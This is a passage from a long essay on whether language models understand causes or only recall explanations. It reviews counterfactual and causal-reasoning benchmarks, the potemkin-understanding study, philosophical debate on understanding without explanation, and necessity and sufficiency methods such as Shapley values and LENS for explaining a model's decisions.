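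Small error rates can greatly change these estimates. When González and Nori randomly changed 5% of the true counterfactual answers, the estimate of PN dropped from 1 to somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9. The drop follows from Pearl's formula, PN = [P(y) − P(yₓ′)] / P(x, y). Only 66 of the 400 numbers are divisible by 6, so P(y) and P(x, y) are both 0.165. P(yₓ′), the probability that a number would be divisible by 6 if it were not divisible by 3, should be 0. If errors raise it to 0.05, PN falls to (0.165 − 0.05) / 0.165, or about 0.7. If they raise it to 0.2, PN becomes negative.

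GPT-3.5's result suggests that it had learned facts or patterns about divisibility that it could not use under a new assumption. Another possible explanation is that it answered without applying the assumption, because 10 can never be divisible by 3. A system that does this gets the counterfactual question wrong without making a mistake in arithmetic.

GPT-4 could also have succeeded by memorising the rule, without understanding why it holds. The rule works like an AND gate whose inputs are divisibility by 2 and by 3, and the counterfactual questions change only one of those inputs, so a system could answer them all from a four-row table. The test can still distinguish a system that knows the rule from one that has only memorised which numbers are divisible by 6.

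### Errors that cancel out

A model can also get the right PN and PS if its mistakes cancel out. For example, 10 would be divisible by 6 if it were divisible by 3, but 11 would not. A model that gets both cases wrong still gets the true PS for the pair, ½. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces these averages with error rates calculated case by case.

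For each case, they work out which of three descriptions is correct:

- The cause and the effect both occurred, and the cause was necessary.
- The cause and the effect both occurred, but the cause was not necessary.
- The question of necessity does not arise, because the cause or the effect was absent.

They then check which description follows from the model's own answers. The *necessity inconsistency rate* is the proportion of cases in which the two differ. They define a *sufficiency inconsistency rate* in the same way. A model with a necessity inconsistency rate of 0 must have the right PN, but a model can have the right PN and still get many individual cases wrong.

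To judge whether a cause was necessary, a model has to answer both the direct and the counterfactual question correctly for the same case, so counting mistakes on each kind of question separately would not be enough. A model that always got exactly one of the two right could have an error rate of only one half on each kind of question without ever reaching a correct verdict.

### Familiar problems with new parts

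If a model has memorised the answers to a published test, it should do worse when the questions change. *RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) automates such changes and sorts the questions into three levels. *Observe* questions are the originals. *Mutate* questions have new numbers or irrelevant additions but require the same reasoning. *Imagine* questions keep the original text and add a statement that revises part of it.

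For example, suppose a woman has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. She makes $18. A mutated question might start with 20 eggs, while an imagine question might add "suppose she bakes with 6 eggs instead", so that she makes $14. The program that creates the questions translates the original problem into computer code, alters the code and runs it to get the correct answer. Xu and colleagues checked samples of the altered problems by hand and found that at most 7% of any type were faulty.

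Most of the GPT, Llama and Phi models tested solved about 95% of the original problems in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. For nearly all of them, accuracy fell by around 10% when only the numbers changed, and fell further on imagine questions. On CLadder, a set of questions about cause and probability, imagine questions lowered accuracy by about 20%.

The drop from changing the numbers is the clearest sign of memorisation, because the wording and the method stay the same. Harder arithmetic may explain some of the drop, since the program picks numbers at random and people who write school problems usually choose convenient ones. Even so, a system that had learned only the method should not lose so much.

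Models did much worse on imagine questions with three steps than on original questions with seven, so the extra step that imagine questions usually require does not explain the poor results on them. Most models improved considerably when the prompt included worked examples of both original and altered problems. This suggests that some of the failures came from the unfamiliar format, because a few examples can show a model what kind of answer is expected but are unlikely to give it a causal model it lacks.

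Xu and colleagues also applied Hüyük's inconsistency rates to 50 of the mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, did best. GPT-4 was among the weakest, although it had come very close on divisibility by 6.

In the CRUXEval test, models predict the output of short computer programs. Xu and colleagues replaced operators with their opposites and swapped the two branches of "if" statements, much as we swapped the adder's OR gate for an AND gate. Accuracy fell even when they made these changes directly in the code, which barely affected the difficulty. The original test is public, so models could have learned some of its answers. But models are given the altered program when they answer, so CRUXEval tests whether a model can follow a changed mechanism, not whether it already had a model of the original one.

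### Naming only the inputs that mattered

*TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing Bieger and Thórisson's demand for "no more and no less". It used Mealy machines, abstract devices that move between a limited number of states. The current state and latest inputs determine each output and the next state. The models received each machine's complete rules and a record of what it had done.

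One example is a program that manages proposed software changes. On the first day, the tests pass, a reviewer approves, and the program sends the change on to review. Both inputs are necessary for that result. On the second day, the tests fail, nobody approves, and the program reports a hold. Neither input matters this time, because every combination of inputs leads to a hold from the program's current state.

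In the simulation task, a model had to work out each output and the state that followed. In the causal task, it had to find the smallest set of inputs that were necessary for a given output. The prompt explained exactly how to test whether an input was necessary. These are the percentages of steps that the models got right, leaving out the causal steps at which no input was necessary:

| Model | Simulation | Necessary inputs |
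|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.6 | 32.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.7 | 24.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 75.3 | 21.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.6 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with extended reasoning | 77.8 | 24.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.0 | 32.1 |

When the models without extended reasoning were wrong, they listed unnecessary inputs more than 94% of the time. A similar mistake with the adder would be to explain the carry with "A is 1, B is 0 and C is 1", when A and C are enough. These answers are much shorter than a full printout, but they also include information the explanation doesn't need.

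An outcome can have more than one minimal set of causes, so a model might have lost marks for a correct answer that the examiners did not expect. Holzer and colleagues checked for this by accepting every valid alternative, and no model's score changed by more than 2.6 points.

They also hid three quarters of each machine's rules. DeepSeek V3.2's score on simulation fell from 79.5% to 31.8%, but its score for naming causes fell only from 24.4% to 21.0%. They concluded that the model had not been using the rules to work out causes even when all of them were shown. It often copied every condition attached to a step, which gives the right answer when all of them matter.

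Extended reasoning helped with steps where no input was necessary. When Holzer and colleagues included these steps, DeepSeek V3.2 got 79.2% of all the causal steps right with extended reasoning and 3.7% without it. They describe its method as brute force, because the model generated more than 20,000 words and word fragments per problem and tested one alternative after another. That seems too harsh, since checking whether an input was necessary means changing it, rerunning the machine and comparing the results. A system that does this correctly is using a causal model, even if it is slow.

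### Questions without a single answer

Unlike the adder and the Mealy machines, most things that people want explained don't have definite rules. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave newer models 220 open-ended questions such as "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" These questions have no single correct answer, so they graded the explanations. One score measures whether the causal links are clear and supported within the answer. The other measures whether the answer sticks to the premise, covers the important mechanisms and acknowledges uncertainty. GPT-5.5 had the best average, at 64.62 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 56.33.

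These figures are not percentages of correct answers, and they are weak evidence about memorisation because Wang and colleagues adapted their questions from public websites, where models may have read other people's answers. The first score also gives credit for a clear causal link whether or not it is true, and another language model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers. The results do show that recent models still lose track of a premise or skip steps in a long causal story.

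Wang and colleagues asked different questions, so their results do not show whether these models would still fail the older tests. A model that can prove new theorems, as some now can, would probably answer correctly about Rafa's party.

### Theorems that nobody had proved

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that language models can do more than retrieve answers. In November 2026, models at Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. Both proofs have formal versions that a computer can check step by step. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains the conjecture by comparing two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the rows are (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, too, the two differ only in their plus and minus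 signs. Small circuits that add and multiply can compute the determinant, but Valiant conjectured that no such circuit can compute the permanent as the table grows.

The models could not have retrieved a proof that VP ≠ VNP, because nobody had written one. They might still have assembled it from familiar techniques, but the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur thinks the work goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. Two AI companies released their proofs about four hours apart. The proofs share some ideas but differ at several key steps.

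In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentions several other open problems that AI has solved. His favourite was a weaker result, that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent of a table with n rows must grow at least as fast as n² log log n.

These proofs show that language models can solve problems whose answers they have not already seen. They do not contradict the findings about school mathematics, because the same system can work out one answer and remember another, just as a mathematician who can prove new theorems still recites the multiplication table from memory. We therefore can't infer from one proof whether the system worked out its next explanation or remembered it.

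The proofs also cover little of Bieger and Thórisson's test. VP ≠ VNP concerns what every small circuit must fail to do. Identifying the causes of a single event is a different task, and the models in *TempoBench* did it poorly even though they could simulate the machines well. A proof also doesn't require changing the level of explanation. It is correct if each step follows, and a program can check the steps without testing whether the system that wrote them could explain the idea to someone else.

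### Other reasons for failure and success

A system may have a good causal model and still be misled by the wording of a question. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave language models data on the health effects of a drink called either HealthPlus or UltraSugar. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that HealthPlus was healthy and UltraSugar was harmful, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ignored the name but always concluded that the drink was beneficial, even when the data showed it was harmful. An examiner who tried only one name and one set of data could have mistaken any of these patterns for good reasoning.

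Names matter in technical problems too. When Xu and colleagues added irrelevant variables to computer programs, models performed better if those variables had names like "junk_0" than if their names resembled those of the real variables. When Holzer and colleagues rewrote one of their causal problems as a story, correct answers fell from seven out of eight to three. The story gave identical outputs different names, which made it harder to see that changing an input would have made no difference.

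*Caliper* (2026) examined whether models rely on such verbal cues in three well-known tests of causal reasoning. It presents its findings as a weakness in the usual method of asking questions without worked examples, not as a limit on what models could do with training or better prompts.

Questions about invented facts prevent a model from relying on what it already knows, but they may also be harder in other ways. *MemoReason* (2026) therefore creates true and fictitious versions of a document from the same template, so both have the same structure and require the same reasoning. Models still did worse on the fictitious versions, which is better evidence that they rely on memory than a comparison between two unrelated tests.

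A model's refusal to accept a false premise is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues cite research in which models reverted to real-world facts when a premise conflicted with what they had learned. This might mean that a model can't set aside memorised facts, or only that it tends to correct the user. An examiner can reduce the ambiguity by asking about things that could easily have been otherwise, such as "suppose C had been 0", where there is nothing to correct.

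Success can also be misleading, because a model that has practised on counterfactual puzzles may have learned little beyond how to solve that kind of puzzle. Hüyük and colleagues point out that testing a model on the task it was trained on can't show whether it has learned to reason or is recalling its training examples. They therefore tested their models on relationships different from those used in training. For example, a model that has learned how A affects B and how B affects C should be able to work out how A affects C. Training carried over well in this direction, but less well when the model had to work out one of the separate links after learning about the whole chain.

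Holzer and colleagues found similarly mixed results when they trained small models on their puzzles. One version of Llama scored 63.5% on CLadder's questions about indirect effects, compared with 43.9% for a version trained only on general instructions. But on questions about direct effects, a small Qwen model did worse after the training than before it. On the puzzles themselves, no trained model correctly named the necessary inputs on more than 17% of the steps that had any.

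### Testing a change of level

None of these studies asks a system to explain the same event at two levels, which is the method that most clearly separates TABLE from GATES. *RE-IMAGINE* changes a program's mechanism but describes it in the same terms throughout, and *TempoBench* asks only about inputs.

A direct test would need several circuits with the same table of inputs and outputs but different wiring. The examiner could first ask which inputs caused the carry, and the answer would be the same for every circuit. The examiner could then ask how the gates produced the carry, and what would happen if one particular gate were replaced. Those answers would depend on the wiring, so a system that had only memorised the standard textbook adder would get them right for one circuit and wrong for the others.

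The examiner would also have to decide how the system learns about the wiring. Giving it a diagram tests whether it can reason from a supplied causal model, as *TempoBench* does. Without a diagram, the test would measure what the system remembers about adders. In a harder version, the system would experiment on an unfamiliar circuit by setting its wires and watching what happens before giving its explanations. To answer correctly, it would have to build the causal model itself.

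## Can a system explain without understanding, or understand without explaining?

An examiner who judges understanding by explanations can wrongly pass a system that states a correct explanation but can't use it. The examiner can also wrongly fail a system that knows how something works but can't put it into words.

### Why exams work for people

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) begins with the exams we give to people. A haiku is a three-line poem with five, seven and five syllables. There are countless ways to misunderstand this, but people misunderstand it in only a few. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will define haikus wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A teacher who hears the right definition can therefore be fairly confident that the student will write haikus correctly.

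*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* defines an *interpretation* of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions, S, such that any interpretation in Fₕ that gets all of S right must be f\*. A language model has *potemkin understanding* if it gets all of S right but its interpretation is not f\*. The name comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

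Keystones for people also work for language models if every interpretation that a model might have (the set Fₗ) is also one that a person might have (the set Fₕ). But models can go wrong in ways that people don't. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't fit the scheme.

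This argument may give people too much credit, since students do memorise definitions they can't apply. Khalifa, in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, accepts that students often learn correct explanations by rote, but holds that these students still understand a little, because understanding comes in degrees. Mancoridis and colleagues grant that we might not trust a student who could state the quadratic formula until we saw the student use it. They tried larger keystones, which added several correct answers about examples to the definition, but this only modestly improved the models' chances of getting ten further questions right. But ten in a row is a strict standard. A model that was right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, would meet it only 35% of the time.

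### Defining a concept and using it

The main experiment covered 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, nine came from game theory, and eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy (carrying on with something because of what you have already spent on it). Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define each concept and marked the definitions themselves. The models got 94.2% of them right. For the concepts that a model had defined correctly, there were three further tasks:

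- In the classification task, the model had to say whether an example was a true instance of the concept. The examples included poems from recent competitions, games written by economics PhD students, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
- In the generation task, it had to produce an instance that met extra conditions. For a literary technique, these might be to write about friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity".
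- In the editing task, it had to change an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one, for example by completing a haiku with a missing section.

The first three columns below give the percentage of wrong answers. The last column comes from a separate experiment and gives the percentage of a model's own examples that it later judged differently.

| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing | Disagreed with itself |
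|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5 | 43 | 36 | 9.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 | 6.5 |

### What the errors mean

The published figures for classification and self-disagreement are twice as high as these because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled them so that guessing would score 1 instead of 0.5. Their overall "potemkin rate" of 0.55 for classification therefore means that the models got 27.5% of the answers wrong, not 55%. They did not double the figures for generation and editing, where the models failed 40% of the time.

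It is hard to say how bad these results are, because nobody gave the same tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues show examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make, but they picked those examples for that purpose. Other tasks look difficult even for someone who understands the concept. One required a payoff table with three choices per player and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. Gemini failed every generation task in game theory, but misclassified only 18% of the examples in that field.

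The psychological biases show the reverse pattern. Claude made no mistakes when it generated or edited examples of them, but it disagreed with the experts on about 31% of the Reddit classifications. The experts were three psychologists, and the majority's choice was treated as correct. A short post may not show whether its writer is catastrophizing, so some of the answers counted as errors may have been reasonable disagreements.

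*Potemkin understanding* also has a very demanding definition. If a model misjudges a single poem, its interpretation differs from f\*, and few people would meet that standard either. *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* makes a related objection to the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had taken GPT's ridiculous mistakes as evidence that it had no model of the world. The essay argues that people have no perfect model either, only messy patterns of thought that approximate one when they work well. It compares GPT with a five-year-old who was asked the same questions. A child who gets some of them wrong still understands some things about the world, and we should be equally careful about what we infer from a model's mistakes.

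Still, occasional slips can't plausibly account for failure rates of 40% by models that had just given the right definition. The experiment is good evidence that defining a concept correctly didn't guarantee these models could use it, but weaker evidence that they had no grasp of it at all.

### Models that disagree with themselves

A model might apply a concept wrongly because it has a mistaken but stable idea of it, like the person who expects eight syllables, or because it has no stable idea of it. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each example to the model that had written it and asked whether it was a true instance.

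This test needs no answer key, so disputed labels can't affect it. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 32% of its examples, while OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering, did so on 1.5%. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models' failures come partly from conflicting ideas of the same concept. That fits GPT-4o well, but not DeepSeek R1, which almost never contradicted itself and still failed more than half of the editing tasks. The test measures consistency rather than accuracy, so someone who consistently believed that haikus follow a 5-8-5 syllable pattern would get a perfect score.

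Mancoridis and colleagues also built an automatic test around MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model answered a question correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and grade its own answers. It also had to grade versions of the answers into which it had inserted a subtle error. About 31% of the grades differed from the expected ones (0.62 after doubling). Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test misses cases where a model wrongly approves its own wrong answer. But it is a lower bound only if every unexpected grade reflects a misunderstanding. A model might instead have failed to insert a real error and then correctly approved the result. o3-mini, which was very consistent about its own examples, gave an unexpected grade about 33% of the time.

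### Evidence from newer models

All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and there seems to be no published rerun of the experiment on the leading models of 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from smaller models. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini in simulated markets where rival sellers compete over location. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in 18.5% to 33.3% of cases, depending on the condition. It turned a correct description into a correct action only once in 135 attempts.

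GPT-5-mini did better. In its best condition, it described a correct strategy 25.9% of the time and carried one out equally often, which *Scaffolding the Strategist* treats as closing the gap. However, the paper's table of results still lists a gap of 14.8% for that condition. The equal rates are consistent with this gap if it counts cases in which the model described a correct strategy but acted wrongly. In that case, the model must have acted correctly but given a wrong description just as often.

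*InvestPhilBench* (2026) reports a gap of this kind in a test based on the methods of expert investors. It suggests models learn to describe Warren Buffett's checks on an investment without learning their order or which failures should end the process. Neither study shows how often the strongest current models define a concept correctly and then misuse it.

### People who think they can explain

People often overestimate how well they understand something until they try to explain it. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, locks and flush toilets, then to explain in detail, step by step, how each one works, and then to rate their understanding again. The ratings dropped because people discovered that they knew less than they had thought. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory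 depth*. The illusion was much weaker or absent for film plots and for procedures such as baking cookies. People were especially overconfident about devices with many visible parts, perhaps because they mistook seeing the parts for knowing how they work.

Asking people to explain how a flush toilet works is a good test of their understanding because few have memorised an explanation. They have to build one from what they know, which makes the gaps in their knowledge obvious. A language model was probably trained on many explanations of flush toilets, so the same request reveals much less about its understanding.

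The people who could not explain how a toilet works could still use one, just as a driver can know the pedals but not the engine. An examiner who asked only about the mechanism would miss this practical knowledge.

### Lipton's four routes to understanding

What someone can't explain may include the mechanism itself. In a 2009 essay called "Understanding without Explanation", the philosopher Peter Lipton argued that we can understand why something is so without having an explanation of it. Khalifa sets out the reasoning. A good explanation can tell us what caused something, that it had to happen, that it could have happened in a certain way, or how it fits with other things. Lipton holds that understanding consists of this knowledge, whether or not an explanation supplied it. He gives other ways to acquire each kind:

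- We can learn causes by watching or handling things. Planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky, and a moving model of the solar system can show us why even if we couldn't describe it afterwards.
- We can learn that something must be so from an argument that doesn't explain it. Galileo asked what would happen if heavy objects fell faster than light ones. A light stone tied to a heavy one should slow it down, but the two together are heavier and should fall faster. Since both can't be true, weight can't make the difference.
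- We can learn what was possible from a false explanation. Suppose that a firm hires Jones for his long experience. Considering whether it could have hired him for his other, unremarkable qualifications helps us see that he would not have got the job without the experience.
- We can learn how things fit together from analogies. Physics students often recognise that a new problem resembles one they have solved before they can state what the two have in common.

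Khalifa replies that explanation is still the ideal, because each of Lipton's cases has a correct explanation that would give us everything the other route does and more. Someone who can state that the Earth overtakes Mars on an inner orbit knows what the person watching the model knows, and can also work out when Mars will next appear to go backwards. The other routes are also unreliable. "Either the carry is 1 or unicorns exist; unicorns don't exist; so the carry is 1" is a valid argument, adapted from one of Khalifa's, but it gives us no idea why the carry is 1.

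Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, goes further and argues that understanding why something happens is grasping a correct explanation of it. Whether this contradicts Lipton depends on whether someone can grasp an explanation without being able to state it. If so, the person watching the model has grasped one, and the disagreement is largely about the meaning of "explanation". An examiner who accepts only stated explanations would fail that person either way. Khalifa's view suggests it would be fairer to give some credit for an understanding that a good explanation would improve.

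### Skill that nobody can put into words

Lipton and Khalifa both set aside knowing *how* to do things, such as how to sew. People who test machines can't ignore it so easily, because a machine may have a skill with or without a causal model.

People who catch a high ball control how the angle of their gaze changes as they run. In 2010, Nick Reed, Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes asked people how this angle changes during a catch. Most could not say, and some confidently chose descriptions that would have made them miss the ball if they had followed them. An explanation test would have underrated these people's skill, but the skill does not show that they understood how balls fly, because a rule about where to look is enough to make the catch.

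Bieger and Thórisson suggest finding the limits of a skill by changing the conditions. They would ask a tennis player how they would play in microgravity. Someone who understands both tennis and microgravity can work out that the ball would travel in a nearly straight line instead of dropping, but knowing only the strokes isn't enough to work this out.

Animals can't explain anything in words, so researchers test their understanding by changing the conditions of a task. In 2014, Sarah Jelbert and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows tubes of water with food floating out of reach. The crows raised the water by dropping in objects. They preferred sinking objects to floating ones, solid objects to hollow ones, and a tube of water to a tube of sand. But they did not take the width of the tube into account, and they failed when a hidden connection made the water rise in a different tube from the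 one they were using. These results show that the crows were doing more than repeating one movement, and roughly where their knowledge stopped.

Rats may even distinguish observing an event from causing it. In a 2006 experiment, Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues taught rats that a light came before a tone and also before food. When the rats later heard the tone, they looked for food, which makes sense if the tone meant that the light had come on. They looked less often when they produced the tone themselves by pressing a lever, as they would if they attributed the tone to the lever instead of the light. Other researchers later suggested that pressing the lever simply got in the way of looking for food.

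### Showing the cause instead of stating it

Bieger and Thórisson avoid part of this problem by accepting demonstrations and low-level languages as well as ordinary sentences. For the adder with A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1, a system could turn A off and back on to show that the carry goes off without it, do the same with C, and then turn on B to show that the carry stays on. This demonstration identifies A and C as the causes as clearly as a sentence would.

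However, a demonstration can have the same fault as a full printout. If a system tried all eight combinations of inputs, the examiner would have to work out which ones answered the question. The examiner should therefore limit the number of actions and decide in advance what each one has to show.

Some facts are also difficult to demonstrate. The system can't turn off gravity, or show by one action that something could never have happened. Bieger and Thórisson prefer a system that can both act and describe its plan, because the examiner then has more ways to test it.

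### Explanations that name no causes

Mathematics raises a different difficulty. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm describes a view, going back at least to Aristotle, that we understand why something is so when we know its cause. But numbers don't cause anything, and we still ask why theorems are true.

The sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n is n(n + 1)/2. We can prove this by showing that it holds for 1, and that whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. The proof is sound, but many people feel that it doesn't show why the formula works. They may prefer to pair the numbers off. From 1 to 100, the pairs 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on each add up to 101, and there are 50 of them, so the total is 5,050. Philosophers disagree about whether the second proof really explains more or readers just find it more satisfying. If it really does explain more, a system could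 prove a theorem without being able to explain it.

Mathematics can also explain facts about the world. In 1736, Leonhard Euler showed that no one could walk through the city of Königsberg and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. Each time walkers pass through a part of the city, they use one bridge to enter and another to leave. Every part except the start and the finish must therefore have an even number of bridges, but all four parts of Königsberg had an odd number. The lengths of the bridges and the walkers' routes make no difference. This explanation leaves out everything irrelevant, as Bieger and Thórisson demand, and it does not name any event that stopped anyone.

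Similarly, we can explain why the adder's two half-adders can never both produce a carry either by tracing the wires or by arithmetic. Each carry is worth 2, so two carries would mean a total of at least 4, but three binary digits add up to at most 3. The arithmetic explanation doesn't refer to any gates and holds for any circuit that adds three digits this way.

Bieger and Thórisson's theory allows such answers, because a phenomenon can have relations that are not causal. But their account of the explanation test concentrates on causes, so an examiner who followed it too literally might reject the answer about totals. The examiner can still test understanding by asking about changes, such as whether there could be two carries if the adder had to add four digits. There could, because the total might then be 4. A system that had only memorised "never two carries" would probably get this wrong.

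### Follow-up questions that help

Suppose a system has answered "A and C are both 1" and the examiner suspects that it is reciting. Drawing on the three tasks used by Mancoridis and colleagues, the examiner can ask the system to turn the carry off by changing one input (A or C will do, but not B), to invent a case in which B matters, and to judge whether B matters in some new cases. Later, in a separate conversation, the examiner can show the system the case it invented and ask about it again.

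These questions can expose a system that has only learned a sentence. But a system could answer them all from a table of results, so the examiner must also ask about changes to the gates. If a system may understand more than it can express, the examiner can let it either state the answer or demonstrate it.

To separate slips from misunderstandings, the examiner can vary the questions and see where the mistakes fall. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every middle line wrong, while someone who miscounts can slip on any line. This method needs many questions, and it works best when the examiner can guess what the misunderstanding might be.

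Follow-up questions can't remove that dependence on guesswork. For any finite set of questions, some interpretation would produce right answers to all of them and a wrong answer to another, so an examiner always has to assume something about how the system might fail. Random sampling can help. If a system correctly answers 30 randomly chosen questions of one kind, we can be about 95% confident that it would get fewer than 10% of such questions wrong. But we learn much less about other kinds, and a developer who knows which kinds to expect can train the system on them.

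The examiner also cannot completely rule out the opposite mistake, failing a system that understands. A system may have an accurate model of the adder but no way to describe it and no control over the wires. It would fail both the spoken and the practical version of the test, however carefully the examiner chose the questions.

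## Which input features were necessary or sufficient for a model's decision?

In the tests described so far, an examiner asks a system to explain something and judges its answer. People can also explain a system's decision themselves, by changing its inputs and checking whether its output changes. This works even for a model that can't describe itself, such as one that approves or rejects loan applications.

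Suppose a lender's model approves a loan if the applicant has either a guarantor (someone who promises to repay the loan if the applicant doesn't) or both a high income and low debt. The three conditions are independent and each holds for half the applicants, so all eight combinations are equally likely. The model approves five of them: the four with a guarantor, and the one with a high income, low debt and no guarantor. One applicant, Maya, meets all three conditions and gets the loan.

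### Two routes to one decision

Maya's guarantor was enough for approval. Her high income and low debt were also enough together, though neither was enough alone. There are therefore two minimal sufficient sets, and no single condition was necessary. Without the guarantor, the model would still have approved her because of her income and debt, and with a lower income or more debt, it would still have approved her because of the guarantor. Her approval was overdetermined, like the output of the OR gate when both inputs are on.

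To get a refusal, we have to remove the guarantor and also change Maya's income or debt. Under Halpern's newer definition of an actual cause, the guarantor and the high income are together a cause of the approval, and so are the guarantor and the low debt. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) proves that if a model's inputs don't affect one another, and some other combination of input values would have changed the decision, then every minimal sufficient set contains at least part of an actual cause. So we can look for minimal sufficient sets without checking separately that their members played a causal role.

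### What Shapley values leave out

Many explanation tools give each feature a score instead of listing sets. The most popular scores are *Shapley values*, which come from a method for dividing a payoff among the players of a game. To calculate them for Maya, we start with the chance of approval when we know nothing about an applicant, which is 5/8, or 0.625. We then reveal her three conditions one at a time and record how much each one raises the chance. A condition's Shapley value is its average increase over all six orders.

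If we reveal the guarantor first, the chance of approval rises by 0.375, from 0.625 to 1. If we reveal it second, the chance rises by 0.25, from 0.75 to 1. If we reveal it last, nothing changes, because her income and debt already guarantee approval. Each case occurs in two of the six orders, so the guarantor's value is (2 × 0.375 + 2 × 0.25 + 2 × 0) / 6, or about 0.21. A high income adds 0.125 if it comes first, 0.25 if only low debt comes before it, and nothing otherwise. Its value is about 0.08, and low debt has the same value.

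These scores are correct, but they don't show the two routes to approval. Income and debt have a combined score of 0.17, less than the guarantor's 0.21, although the pair is also enough for approval on its own. A reader might also think that losing her guarantor would have lowered Maya's chance of approval by 0.21, when it would have made no difference. Watson and colleagues point out that the chance we calculate at each step already measures sufficiency. The average combines the sets that matter with those that don't, so they propose reporting the sets.

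### How LENS finds the sets

Their method is called LENS, short for Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency. It works with *factors*, which are conditions that an input may or may not meet, such as "has a guarantor" or "has a high income and low debt". For a factor c and an outcome y, they define:

- **Sufficiency:** P(y | c), the proportion of inputs meeting the condition that have the outcome. This is the precision of a rule that predicts y whenever c holds.
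- **Necessity:** P(c | y), the proportion of inputs with the outcome that meet the condition. This is the rule's recall.

For the loan, these are:

| Factor | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 1 | 0.8 |
| High income | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Low debt | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| High income and low debt | 1 | 0.4 |

LENS then proceeds as follows:

1. The user chooses a *context*, meaning a distribution of inputs over which to calculate the probabilities. Here it is the eight equally likely combinations.
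2. The user lists the candidate factors and says which are preferable. Usually a factor with fewer conditions is preferable to one that adds more.
3. The user sets a threshold for sufficiency, such as 0.9.
4. The program draws samples from the context and goes through the factors, starting with the preferable ones. If it has already accepted part of a factor, it skips that factor. Otherwise it estimates the factor's sufficiency and accepts it if the estimate passes the threshold.
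5. The program calculates the necessity of all the accepted factors together, which is the proportion of inputs with the outcome that meet at least one of them.

For Maya, the program accepts the guarantor, rejects income and debt as single factors, and then accepts them as a pair. It skips every combination that includes the guarantor. The two accepted factors have a joint necessity of 1, because every approved applicant meets at least one of them. Watson and colleagues prove that LENS finds all the minimal factors and no others if it has the exact probabilities. With only samples, it uses a statistical test to decide whether a factor passes.

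With a threshold of 0.7, the program would accept "high income" and "low debt" as separate factors and never consider the pair, although the model refuses a quarter of the applicants with a high income. A higher threshold gives more reliable factors, but they may cover fewer of the cases with the outcome.

### Why the guarantor's necessity is both 0.8 and 0

LENS measures necessity as recall. Four of the five approved combinations include a guarantor, so the guarantor's necessity is 0.8. To find out whether Maya needed hers, we remove the guarantor from her application and run the model again. The model still approves the loan, so the guarantor's necessity in her case is 0. Both results are right, because the first covers all the approved combinations and the second only Maya's application.

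Pearl's probability of necessity for the whole group is 0.75, because three quarters of the approved applicants with a guarantor would have failed without one. For Maya it is 0, because we know that she has a high income and low debt.

Recall also depends on who applies. If only one applicant in ten had a guarantor, the guarantor's recall would fall from 0.8 to about 0.31. Pearl's figure would stay at 0.75, because the model would be the same. A condition that the model ignores can also have a high recall. If 99% of applicants fill in the form in English whatever their finances, so will 99% of approved applicants. LENS doesn't report such conditions because they don't pass the threshold for sufficiency.

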